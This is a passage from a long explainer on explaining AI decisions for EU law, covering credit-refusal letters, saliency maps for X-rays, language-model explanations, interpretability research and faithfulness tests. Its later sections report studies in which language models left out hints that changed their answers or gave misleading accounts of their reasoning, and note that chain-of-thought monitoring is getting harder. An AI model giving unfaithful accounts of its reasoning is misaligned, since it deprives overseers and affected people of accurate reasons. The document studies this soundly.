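Sovrano and colleagues used their ratings of ten explanation methods to work out which methods suit which articles of the AI Act. They first decided which properties each article requires of an explanation. For Article 86, an explanation should include all the inputs that mattered and no others, be stable and short, and, to some extent, resist manipulation. They then divided each method's rating for each property by five, the maximum.

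Within each of three categories (fidelity, robustness and complexity), they take a weighted average:

category score = Σ (λ × rating) / Σ λ

The weight λ is 1 for a property the article requires, 0.75 for one it prefers and 0.5 for one it requires in part. The final score is the plain average of the scores in the categories that apply. A method scores zero if it produces the wrong kind of explanation, such as an explanation of a single output when Annex IV calls for a general description of the model. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for fidelity, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, so its final score is 0.8.

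| Provision | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected persons | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, interpretation and oversight by deployers | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical file | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for one output, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract rules that imitate the model. Partial dependence plots show how the average estimate changes with one input. The same calculation for Article 86 gives 0.67 for both RuleSHAP and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

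The decimals make the ranking look more reliable than it is, because the ratings are expert judgements based on ChatGPT drafts, although the researchers changed every one. The ratings only allow comparisons among these ten methods. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not vary the ratings.

If approximating the Shapley values lowered both of SHAP's fidelity ratings from 5 to 3, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below the score for Anchors. None of the properties covers the choice of reference group or whether the applicant can act on the explanation.

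The scores can help a lender draw up a shortlist. Sovrano and colleagues also suggest using a method such as SHAP for the underlying analysis and presenting counterfactuals or simple rules to the reader.

### The letter

The hypothetical lender can do the same. It uses the attributions to decide which reasons to mention and in what order, and reruns the network to check every statement about what would have happened. The table below shows the full letter on the left and the legal requirement each part meets on the right.

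| Letter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. | Consumer Credit Directive: prompt notice of the refusal |
| We made this decision automatically. Our computer system estimated a 30 per cent risk that you would fail to repay, and we refuse every application at 20 per cent or more. | AI Act: the system's role. Directive: the use of automated processing and its effect on the decision. GDPR: the existence of an automated decision |
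| The system used three facts. You missed payments in May and June 2026, your debts equal 60 per cent of your yearly income, and you have had credit for 14 months. | AI Act: the main elements of the decision. GDPR: the data used |
| The missed payments counted most. Without them, the estimate would have been 17 per cent and we would have approved the loan. | Directive and GDPR: the logic, as the lender actually applied it to her |
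| Compared with a typical applicant, your debts and short credit history also raised the estimate, but by less. | AI Act: the main elements. Directive and GDPR: the logic |
| Paying off your debts would not have changed our decision. | None, but it prevents a costly misunderstanding |
| We count missed payments for 12 months, so these two will stop counting in July 2027. You can apply again then, but we cannot promise to approve the loan. | None, but it tells her what she can do |
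| We consider missed payments because, in our records, people who had recently missed one were three times as likely to default on a new loan. | Data protection guidelines: why the data are relevant, with any statistics used |
| The estimate may be wrong for you. We built the system on loans from years of steady growth, and it is less accurate for people with a short credit history. | Directive: the risks of the automated processing |
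| If any of these facts is wrong, tell us. We will correct it and assess you again. | GDPR: correction of personal data |
| You can also give us your view, challenge the decision and ask for a review by calling the number above. An employee who has the power to approve the loan will consider your case. | Directive and GDPR: her view, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

The letter leaves out the figure of 12.3 because it is an average over six orders of switching, and nobody could check it against a real decision. The fall from 30 to 17 per cent comes from one rerun of the network, which a supervisor can repeat. A reader who saw both figures would also reasonably wonder why the missed payments were worth both 12.3 and 13 points.

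Every statement needs support in the lender's files. If the lender can't show that people with missed payments defaulted three times as often, it must delete that sentence. The promise about July 2027 also binds the lender in practice. If it retrains the network before then to count missed payments for two years, those payments will still count against an applicant who waited.

A lender that refuses thousands of applicants may want a language model to write the letters. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which examines social disparities in such texts, gives a prompt for this. The prompt contains the three largest SHAP values, figures for accepted applicants, the estimate and the threshold for refusal. It also lists protected attributes, such as sex or race, with a note that the prediction did not use them.

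A lender has no reason to include protected attributes in the information it gives a language model to write the letter, since they could affect the tone or content even if they played no part in the decision. SHAP values don't show what would have reversed the refusal, so a language model given only these values would have to guess. It is safer for staff to write the sentences once and for ordinary software to insert the facts and the results of rerunning the credit model with changed inputs.

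## Explaining a medical image reading or a language model's answer

The lender could rerun its network with one fact changed and put the result in a letter. This method works poorly for the X-ray network, because changing one pixel in a million has almost no effect and means nothing to a radiologist. Developers usually explain image networks with saliency maps, such as the coloured area on the X-ray, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

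### How Grad-CAM colours an image

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known ways to make such a map. The method works on many existing image networks without retraining, and starts from the feature maps in the last layer that still preserves the layout of the image. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern appears. One might respond to thin bright lines and another to branching blood vessels.

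The software first calculates gradients. The gradient for a cell is the rate at which the score for a finding, such as a collapsed lung, would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient across a map becomes the map's weight:

*w*_*k* = (1/*Z*) Σ_*i* Σ_*j* ∂*y* / ∂*A*^*k*_*ij*

where *y* is the score, *A*^*k* is feature map number *k*, *i* and *j* are the row and column of a cell, and *Z* is the number of cells. The software then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets negative results to zero:

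*L* = max(0, Σ_*k* *w*_*k* *A*^*k*)

For example, a network might have two feature maps of four cells each. Each map's weight is the average of its gradients, so gradients of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 give the first map a weight of 0.6, and gradients of −0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.2 give the second a weight of −0.2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
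| Map 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The software stretches the last row over the X-ray as a two-by-two grid and colours the bottom left most strongly.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, such as a dog when the map is meant to show a cat. This makes sense for photographs, but on an X-ray a negative value can be evidence that the patient is healthy. If map 2 responds to blood vessels, the −0.6 may come from vessels that reach the edge of the chest, which are evidence against a collapsed lung. A radiologist deciding whether to believe the flag would want to see this evidence, but the finished picture leaves the area blank.

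Averaging across the image loses information. If a pattern raised the score on the left side of the chest and lowered it equally on the right, its map would get a weight of zero and disappear from the result.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks in the original work had final maps of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray, each cell would cover about 3 centimetres of the chest, but the lung edge that reveals a collapse is a very thin line. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the highlighted areas in ordinary photographs. Their results imply that the box fitted the object in about 62 per cent of the images the network had classified correctly, which was better than the other methods they tried on that network.

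### Integrated gradients

For a finer map, the device company could use integrated gradients, which gives every pixel a number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a fault in plain gradients. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant even though it produced the whole score.

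Integrated gradients moves from a baseline to the real input in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the total change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. For input *i*, the formula is

IG_*i* = (*x*_*i* − *x*′_*i*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*_*i* ] d*t*

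where *F* is the network, *x* the real input, *x*′ the baseline, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The results add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real input and the baseline, as Shapley values do. The method needs only 20 to 300 runs of the network, so it is practical for a million pixels.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can still disagree. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

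The baseline has the same role as the reference group in a credit explanation, and a bad choice can hide the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, but the air around a collapsed lung also looks black on an X-ray. For a completely black pixel, *x*_*i* − *x*′_*i* is zero, so the method gives it zero attribution, however much the network relied on it. The company could use an average healthy X-ray as the baseline instead, but should record that choice in the technical file.

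### What the coloured area leaves out

As Ghassemi and colleagues objected, a coloured patch shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. In the two-by-two example, the picture would be the same if map 1 responded to drains instead of thin lines.

The highlighted patch also doesn't show why its contents count as disease. If a lung has collapsed, the map can't show whether the network responded to the missing blood vessels or to something else in that area. A map may correctly cover an enlarged heart without showing that the heart's width mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address how inputs interact or what logic the network follows.

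Developers can add a list of named findings to the output, so that "chest drain" appears beside "collapsed lung". This helps the radiologist check the image, but most networks calculate all the findings in parallel, so one finding is not necessarily a reason for another. Only networks built on named concepts are designed to base the diagnosis on the named findings.

Software can also show the radiologist similar past cases. The network's later layers turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the software searches an archive for the images with the closest lists. If eight of the ten closest images show a chest drain, the radiologist has good reason to suspect that the drain influenced the score. However, images can also be close because they come from the same scanner. Unless the network calculates its score from stored examples, the cases shown may not have affected it.

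A radiologist can use a confidence figure to judge how far to trust a finding if the figure is calibrated, meaning that findings shown at 80 per cent are present 80 per cent of the time. If the company checks 200 images with scores of about 0.8 and doctors confirm a collapsed lung in only 120, the software should display 60 per cent for such scores. That figure, like the percentage of flags that are correct, applies only where the disease is about as common as it was in the check.

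Written reports look most like a doctor's explanation, and manufacturers already sell software that produces them. Lunit (2025), a maker of radiology software, advertises automatic reports for X-rays that its product classifies as normal. A report generator learns which sentences usually accompany which images. It could mention a thin line at the lung's edge because reports of collapsed lungs usually do, even if the network based its score for a collapsed lung on a chest drain visible in the X-ray. The radiologist can check whether the line is there, but its presence wouldn't prove that the network used it.

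### What radiologists see in Annalise

Annalise Enterprise CXR, a chest X-ray product from Harrison.ai, has EU certification as a class IIb device, according to SoftwareOne's *Annalise Enterprise CXR*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR* (2024) lists the product's intended users as clinicians who already interpret chest X-rays of patients aged 16 and over.

When a user opens an examination in the Annalise CXR viewer, the number of suspected findings appears beside a bar labelled "Chest X-ray". The example in *Annalise CXR Viewer User Training Materials*, slides on the website of a British hospital partnership, has seven. The screen lists the findings by name, and the hospital can choose which ones appear as priorities. The software can detect up to 124 findings. The user guide defines each one, and the slides advise users to read the definitions.

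For certain findings, the software draws a coloured outline on the image, as Sectra's *Annalise Container CXR* describes. It also shows a confidence bar, which displays both the likelihood of the finding and the model's uncertainty, according to the manufacturer's product description, *Harrison.ai Annalise Enterprise CXR AI chest X-ray* (2025). Likelihood and uncertainty differ because a model could estimate a likelihood of 60 per cent whether it was trained on thousands of similar images or almost none.

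A radiologist might see the name of a finding, an outline near the top of one lung, and a bar showing high likelihood and low uncertainty. She cannot tell from these what in the outlined area led to the result. The user guide gives the manufacturer's definition of the finding, but the network may respond to something different.

Users of the American triage version see less. According to the description published by the consultancy Innolitics, the device "is not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". It only notifies clinicians of suspected findings and supplies results for reordering the reading list. The manufacturer clearly has the technology to draw outlines, so the difference comes from the product's intended purpose.

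### The reasons a language model gives

A language model is a neural network that generates text. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers and calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hospitals can use such models to summarise patient records or suggest diagnoses, and banks can use them to draft credit assessments.

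Suppose the bank gives a language model an applicant's payslips and account statements. The model drafts a recommendation to refuse the loan and lists two reasons, a fall in her income in the spring and a missed payment in May. Although the draft is in plain language, the bank still has to find out whether these reasons affected the recommendation, because they are themselves part of the model's output.

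If a loan officer asks a language model to explain its answer, the model generates the explanation in the same way it generated the answer. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation that produced the answer. It may contain the reasons that people usually give for refusing loans.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can affect the result. But the model also does computation in its layers that never appears in the text, and newer models can do more of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain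 of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A bank therefore cannot assume that a better model's stated reasons will be more complete.

A full record of the computation would be even harder to read than the credit network's 48,000 numbers. Anyone can read the stated reasons, but they may leave out whatever decided the case. This matters because the GDPR requires the bank to explain the principles it "actually applied".

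### Answers with cited sources

Some systems cite documents to support their answers. The software typically searches a collection for relevant passages, gives them to the model with the question, and links the answer to them. Prof. Valmed, a decision-support tool for doctors, links its AI-generated answers to scientific sources, according to SAP's *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*. VDE (2025), a German technology association that helped the tool's maker with certification, reports that a notified body certified the tool as a class IIb device. Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* describes it as the first language model in the world to be cleared as a medical device.

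A cited passage lets a doctor check an answer without knowing anything about the model. Suppose she asks what dose of a drug to give a patient with kidney disease, and the answer links to a guideline for patients with healthy kidneys. She can read the guideline and see that it doesn't support the answer. A trace of the model's internal numbers would be much less useful to her, because she wants to know whether the dose is right.

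A citation doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the cited passage. The model could have generated a drug dose from patterns in its training data and then attached a relevant-looking source. Citations also cannot reveal omissions. If a summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, the summary is dangerous even if every sentence in it links correctly to the notes.

Patients now use medical software with language models too, and they are usually less able than doctors to check a medical source. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc is the first such software the American regulator has cleared for patients to use directly.

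A citation to a refused loan applicant's account statement can prove that she missed a payment in May, but it can't show that the missed payment led to the refusal.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers are trying to get explanations from the numbers inside the model instead of from the text it produces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder. The method trains two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the original model, into a written description. The second tries to recreate the list from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreated list is close to the original.

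They measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the recreated lists) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean list)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions preserved much but not all of the information. The score doesn't directly measure whether the descriptions are true.

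In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. This steered the model to the new rhyme in about half of the attempts. The result is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because changing the supposed cause changed what the model wrote.

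The same description also mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Invented details about the input are easy to catch, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirms them by other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, because each activation requires generating hundreds of words or word parts.

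The descriptions have already helped researchers find faults. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language. This led researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a harder test, an automated investigator had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them. This is a clear improvement, but a bank that must explain every refusal would need a much higher success rate.

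Anthropic is also developing a tool called the J-lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that identifies intermediate steps more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now works on research that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on a model's internal activity, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems.

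Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that they could concisely describe individual units in language models and predict when each unit would be active. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit. Almost none of the units in the last layer of one older image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

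If this holds for medical networks, a radiologist could eventually learn what the network responded to as well as where. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and even a description of every unit would not explain the network's reading of one X-ray. That would also require working out which of thousands of active units mattered and how they combined. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

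### What a hospital or bank can do now

Most of these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital or bank renting a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have. Anthropic has released its code and trained versions for several open models. A bank that runs one of those models itself could use the descriptions to look for possible faults, but shouldn't copy them into a refusal letter.

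Limiting the language model to finding facts is safer for the bank. The model can extract income and missed payments from the documents and link each one to its source so that a loan officer can check it. The bank can then use a points table to assess the applicant, and the table provides the reasons for a refusal. Similarly, a hospital can use a model to find earlier scans and test results in a patient's record and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. The doctor still needs to search the full record for anything important the model may have missed.

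If the bank lets a language model recommend decisions, it can test the stated reasons by changing the documents and rerunning the model. One rerun is not enough, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the missed payment in the statement, and in 3 of 20 without it. The bank then has good evidence that the payment mattered, even though it can't say how the model used it. The bank has to run this test on the version of the model that made the original recommendation, so its contract should require that version to stay available for as long as applicants can ask for an explanation.

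## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A bank can check a single sentence in a refusal letter by rerunning the network with one fact changed. A coloured area on an X-ray or a ranking of 40 inputs is harder to check, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Developers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing something that should alter the explanation, or something that should not, and checking whether the explanation changes. Failing one of these tests can be enough to reject a method, but a method that passes may still be wrong in ways the test did not check.

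### Scramble the weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network learned. If the device company destroys that learning and the map stays the same, the map was not explaining the network. The test has three steps:

1. Produce maps for a few hundred X-rays with the finished network.
2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers, then those in the layer before it, and so on back to the first.
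3. Produce the maps again after each step and calculate their rank correlation with the originals. This is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The method passes if the correlation falls towards 0 and fails if it stays near 1.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper maps, failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning anything. A map that sharply outlines a lung can therefore look convincing even if it shows only the edges in the image and not what the model learned.

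In a second version of the test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The shuffled labels gave the network no information about the real categories, but its integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the object. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations.

Later work has made the verdicts less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images, and that Guided Backprop passed on tasks designed to remove this problem. Results also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested explanations of medical images, one kind of map appeared to fail on a common measure, with a similarity of 0.963 after scrambling. However, the tenths of the image marked as most important before and after scrambling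 overlapped by only 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another popular measure because it can stay misleadingly high.

Some new methods still do badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers left one of its own methods with a rank correlation of about 1.00, although a different measure showed a change.

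### Remove the highest-ranked inputs

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top one should usually change the output most. For the lender with three inputs, replacing the refused applicant's missed payments, debt and credit history one at a time with typical values lowered her estimate by 13, 7 and 3 points. Her attributions come in the same order, so the explanation passes, but an explanation that put her short credit history first would fail.

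When a model has 40 inputs, the bank replaces them one at a time in the order the explanation ranks them, then compares the result with replacing them in random order. For images, the software does the same with small patches.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods this way on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed 5 per cent of the patches at a time, most important first, and recorded the network's confidence. A lower average means that the map found patches the network needed. The table gives the averages for two of the methods, depending on what happened to the removed patches:

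| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance and HiResCAM slightly worse. The black squares were probably so unlike a real scan that they disrupted the network wherever they appeared. When the researchers left the patches out of the calculation, which this type of network allows, both methods clearly beat the random order. A developer who ran only one version of the test could choose the one that gave the preferred result, so a test report should include at least two versions, each compared with a random order.

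Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the methods highlighted the tumour in cancer cases, but that the methods' scores differed widely. Their network classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, which would be too few for clinical use but doesn't invalidate a test of whether the explanations match the network.

### Repeat the run and change the input slightly

To test stability, the bank runs the explanation method 100 times on the same applicant, with a different random sample each time. If the bank gives two main reasons in its letters, the method should rank the same two first, in the same order, in nearly every run. Grad-CAM always passes this test because it involves no sampling.

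The bank then changes the input by an amount that shouldn't matter, such as €10 of income. The device company can shift the X-ray by a few pixels. If the output barely changes but the main reason is different, or the coloured area moves to the other lung, the explanation has probably failed.

Sometimes, however, an explanation should change even when the input barely does. In the miniature credit network, an applicant with no missed payments has an estimated risk of 1.6 per cent whether she uses 49 or 51 per cent of her card limit. Using more of the limit lowers the estimate when she is below half, but raises it when she is above half. A faithful explanation has to reverse between the two, so a method that gave the same explanation for both would be stable but wrong. When a tiny change in the input reverses an explanation, the bank should therefore run the network at several values on either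 side. If the estimated risk does change direction there, the bank has found an oddity in its model that it may need to repair.

### Compare the map with a radiologist's outline

Radiologists can outline a disease on test images, and developers can compare those outlines with the map's coloured areas. One measure is overlap, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Another is the hit rate, the percentage of findings for which the map's strongest point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

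*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same images to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6 per cent worse than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2 per cent below the second group's. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was better than theirs.

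A poor score can result from what the network used or from how the map showed it. The networks recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's strongest point fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. The networks may have used other signs that a patient had a device, or the maps may have shown the wrong location for what the networks used. Saporta and colleagues explain that the comparison cannot show which happened. If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful map will fail this test and an unfaithful one may pass.

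In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on American X-rays. On images that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rates were 57.5 and 38.1 per cent, against 88.8 per cent for the radiologists. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better figure of 91 per cent, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the task.

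Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a hospital could use the maps to tell when a particular flag is wrong. For each flag, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of one network's flags were false. Keeping only the half of the flags in which the network was most confident cut this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3 per cent. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, choosing flags by map concentration made the result slightly worse.

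Both networks had passed the scrambling test, so their maps did depend on what the networks had learned, but wrong flags usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct ones. The researchers measured only one property of the maps, and another might work better. They also did not show the maps to radiologists. Still, their results cast doubt on a common kind of evidence, plausibility ratings for maps of correctly classified images. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heat maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but the network had classified all 100 images correctly. A hospital also needs to know how plausible the maps look when the network is wrong.

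### Plant a false cue

The device company can create a case in which it knows the right explanation. It adds a small grey square to most of the training images that show a collapsed lung and to almost no others, then trains a copy of the network on them. To confirm that the copy relies on the square, it adds squares to healthy images and checks that their collapsed-lung scores rise. A good map should mark the square for this copy, but not for a second copy trained with squares added to randomly chosen images. The bank can run the same test by adding a meaningless number to each loan record, chosen so that the number tracks defaults.

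*Revisiting Sanity Checks* used a similar design, with two objects in each image, one network trained to identify the first, and another trained to identify the second. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer.

Finding an unexpected cue is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for cues without a clear position, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated a cue that the network did not use. The company should therefore count false alarms as well as successes, and include in its tests at least one cue that covers the whole image.

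### When methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants. One of their measures is

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

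If one method lists missed payments and debt as the two main reasons and another lists missed payments and short credit history, they share one reason out of two, so their agreement is one half. Stricter versions of this measure also require shared reasons to have the same position in the list or the same direction of effect.

The explanation methods disagreed more on the German credit data than on a dataset with fewer inputs. They disagreed at least as much when explaining neural networks as when explaining logistic regression. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

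In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which of one network's flags had the most concentrated evidence, but LIME agreed only weakly with either method.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference case and what it means to remove an input. The bank should first give both methods the same reference group. If they still disagree, it can remove the inputs that each method ranks highest, in turn, and see which set changes the model's estimate more.

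Agreement between two explanation methods does not prove that either matches the model, since similar methods can share a fault. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method with a setting that controls the amount of disagreement.

### The criticism of Shapley values

SHAP's usual defence is that Shapley values are the only attributions with certain desirable properties. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact values, with no sampling error, can give an irrelevant input more importance than a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs. Converted into a loan decision, it looks like this:

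| Estimated risk | No other loan | Another loan |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 25% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 20% |

The model's estimate for an applicant with a missed payment and another loan is 20 per cent. The missed payment alone determines this estimate, because the other loan makes no difference for anyone who has missed a payment.

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average estimate is 17.5 per cent. Taking her missed payment into account first raises this to 20, a change of +2.5 points. Taking her other loan into account first raises it to 22.5, and the missed payment then lowers it to 20, a change of −2.5. The missed payment's average effect is therefore zero. The other loan adds 5 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average effect is 2.5 points, the whole difference between her estimate and the average estimate.

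One objection to the early examples was that they used only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answered it in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* with examples that have more values and more classes. Another objection is that the examples are artificial. A lender would be surprised if missing a payment lowered the risk of people who have another loan. The examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show how often it does in real credit networks.

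Defenders of SHAP have a better reply, which is that the critics use "relevant" in a different sense. For the critics, an input is relevant if it helps to guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. Shapley values instead divide the difference between an applicant's estimate and the average, and the other loan does affect that difference. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually a question of which properties one prefers. But Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, who are outside the critics' group, call it debatable in *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) whether the properties that single out Shapley values matter for explaining models.

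The critics' sense is more useful to a refused applicant. If the bank names the other loan as the main reason, she may pay it off and still have a 20 per cent risk. Choosing a different reference case doesn't necessarily help. For example, when she is compared with someone who has neither problem, the other loan is assigned 10 points and the missed payment only 5.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's averaging but score each set of inputs by whether fixing it guarantees the output. If the score is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the missed payment gets 1 and the other loan gets 0. A bank that still uses SHAP can catch the error more simply by removing each reason it plans to name in turn and rerunning the network. Here, removing the other loan leaves the estimate at 20 per cent, so the letter must not give that loan as the reason for the refusal.

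### Reasons a language model leaves out

Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

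Models give unfaithful explanations much less often when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models argued for "yes" both times, which suggests that a preference for one answer came before the reasons. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method detects only omissions that produce a contradiction, so the true rate may be higher.

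These percentages do not apply directly to hospitals or banks. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Exam questions also differ from patient records and loan files. Hospitals and banks still face the same problem, however. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in medical exam questions and found that models sometimes gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

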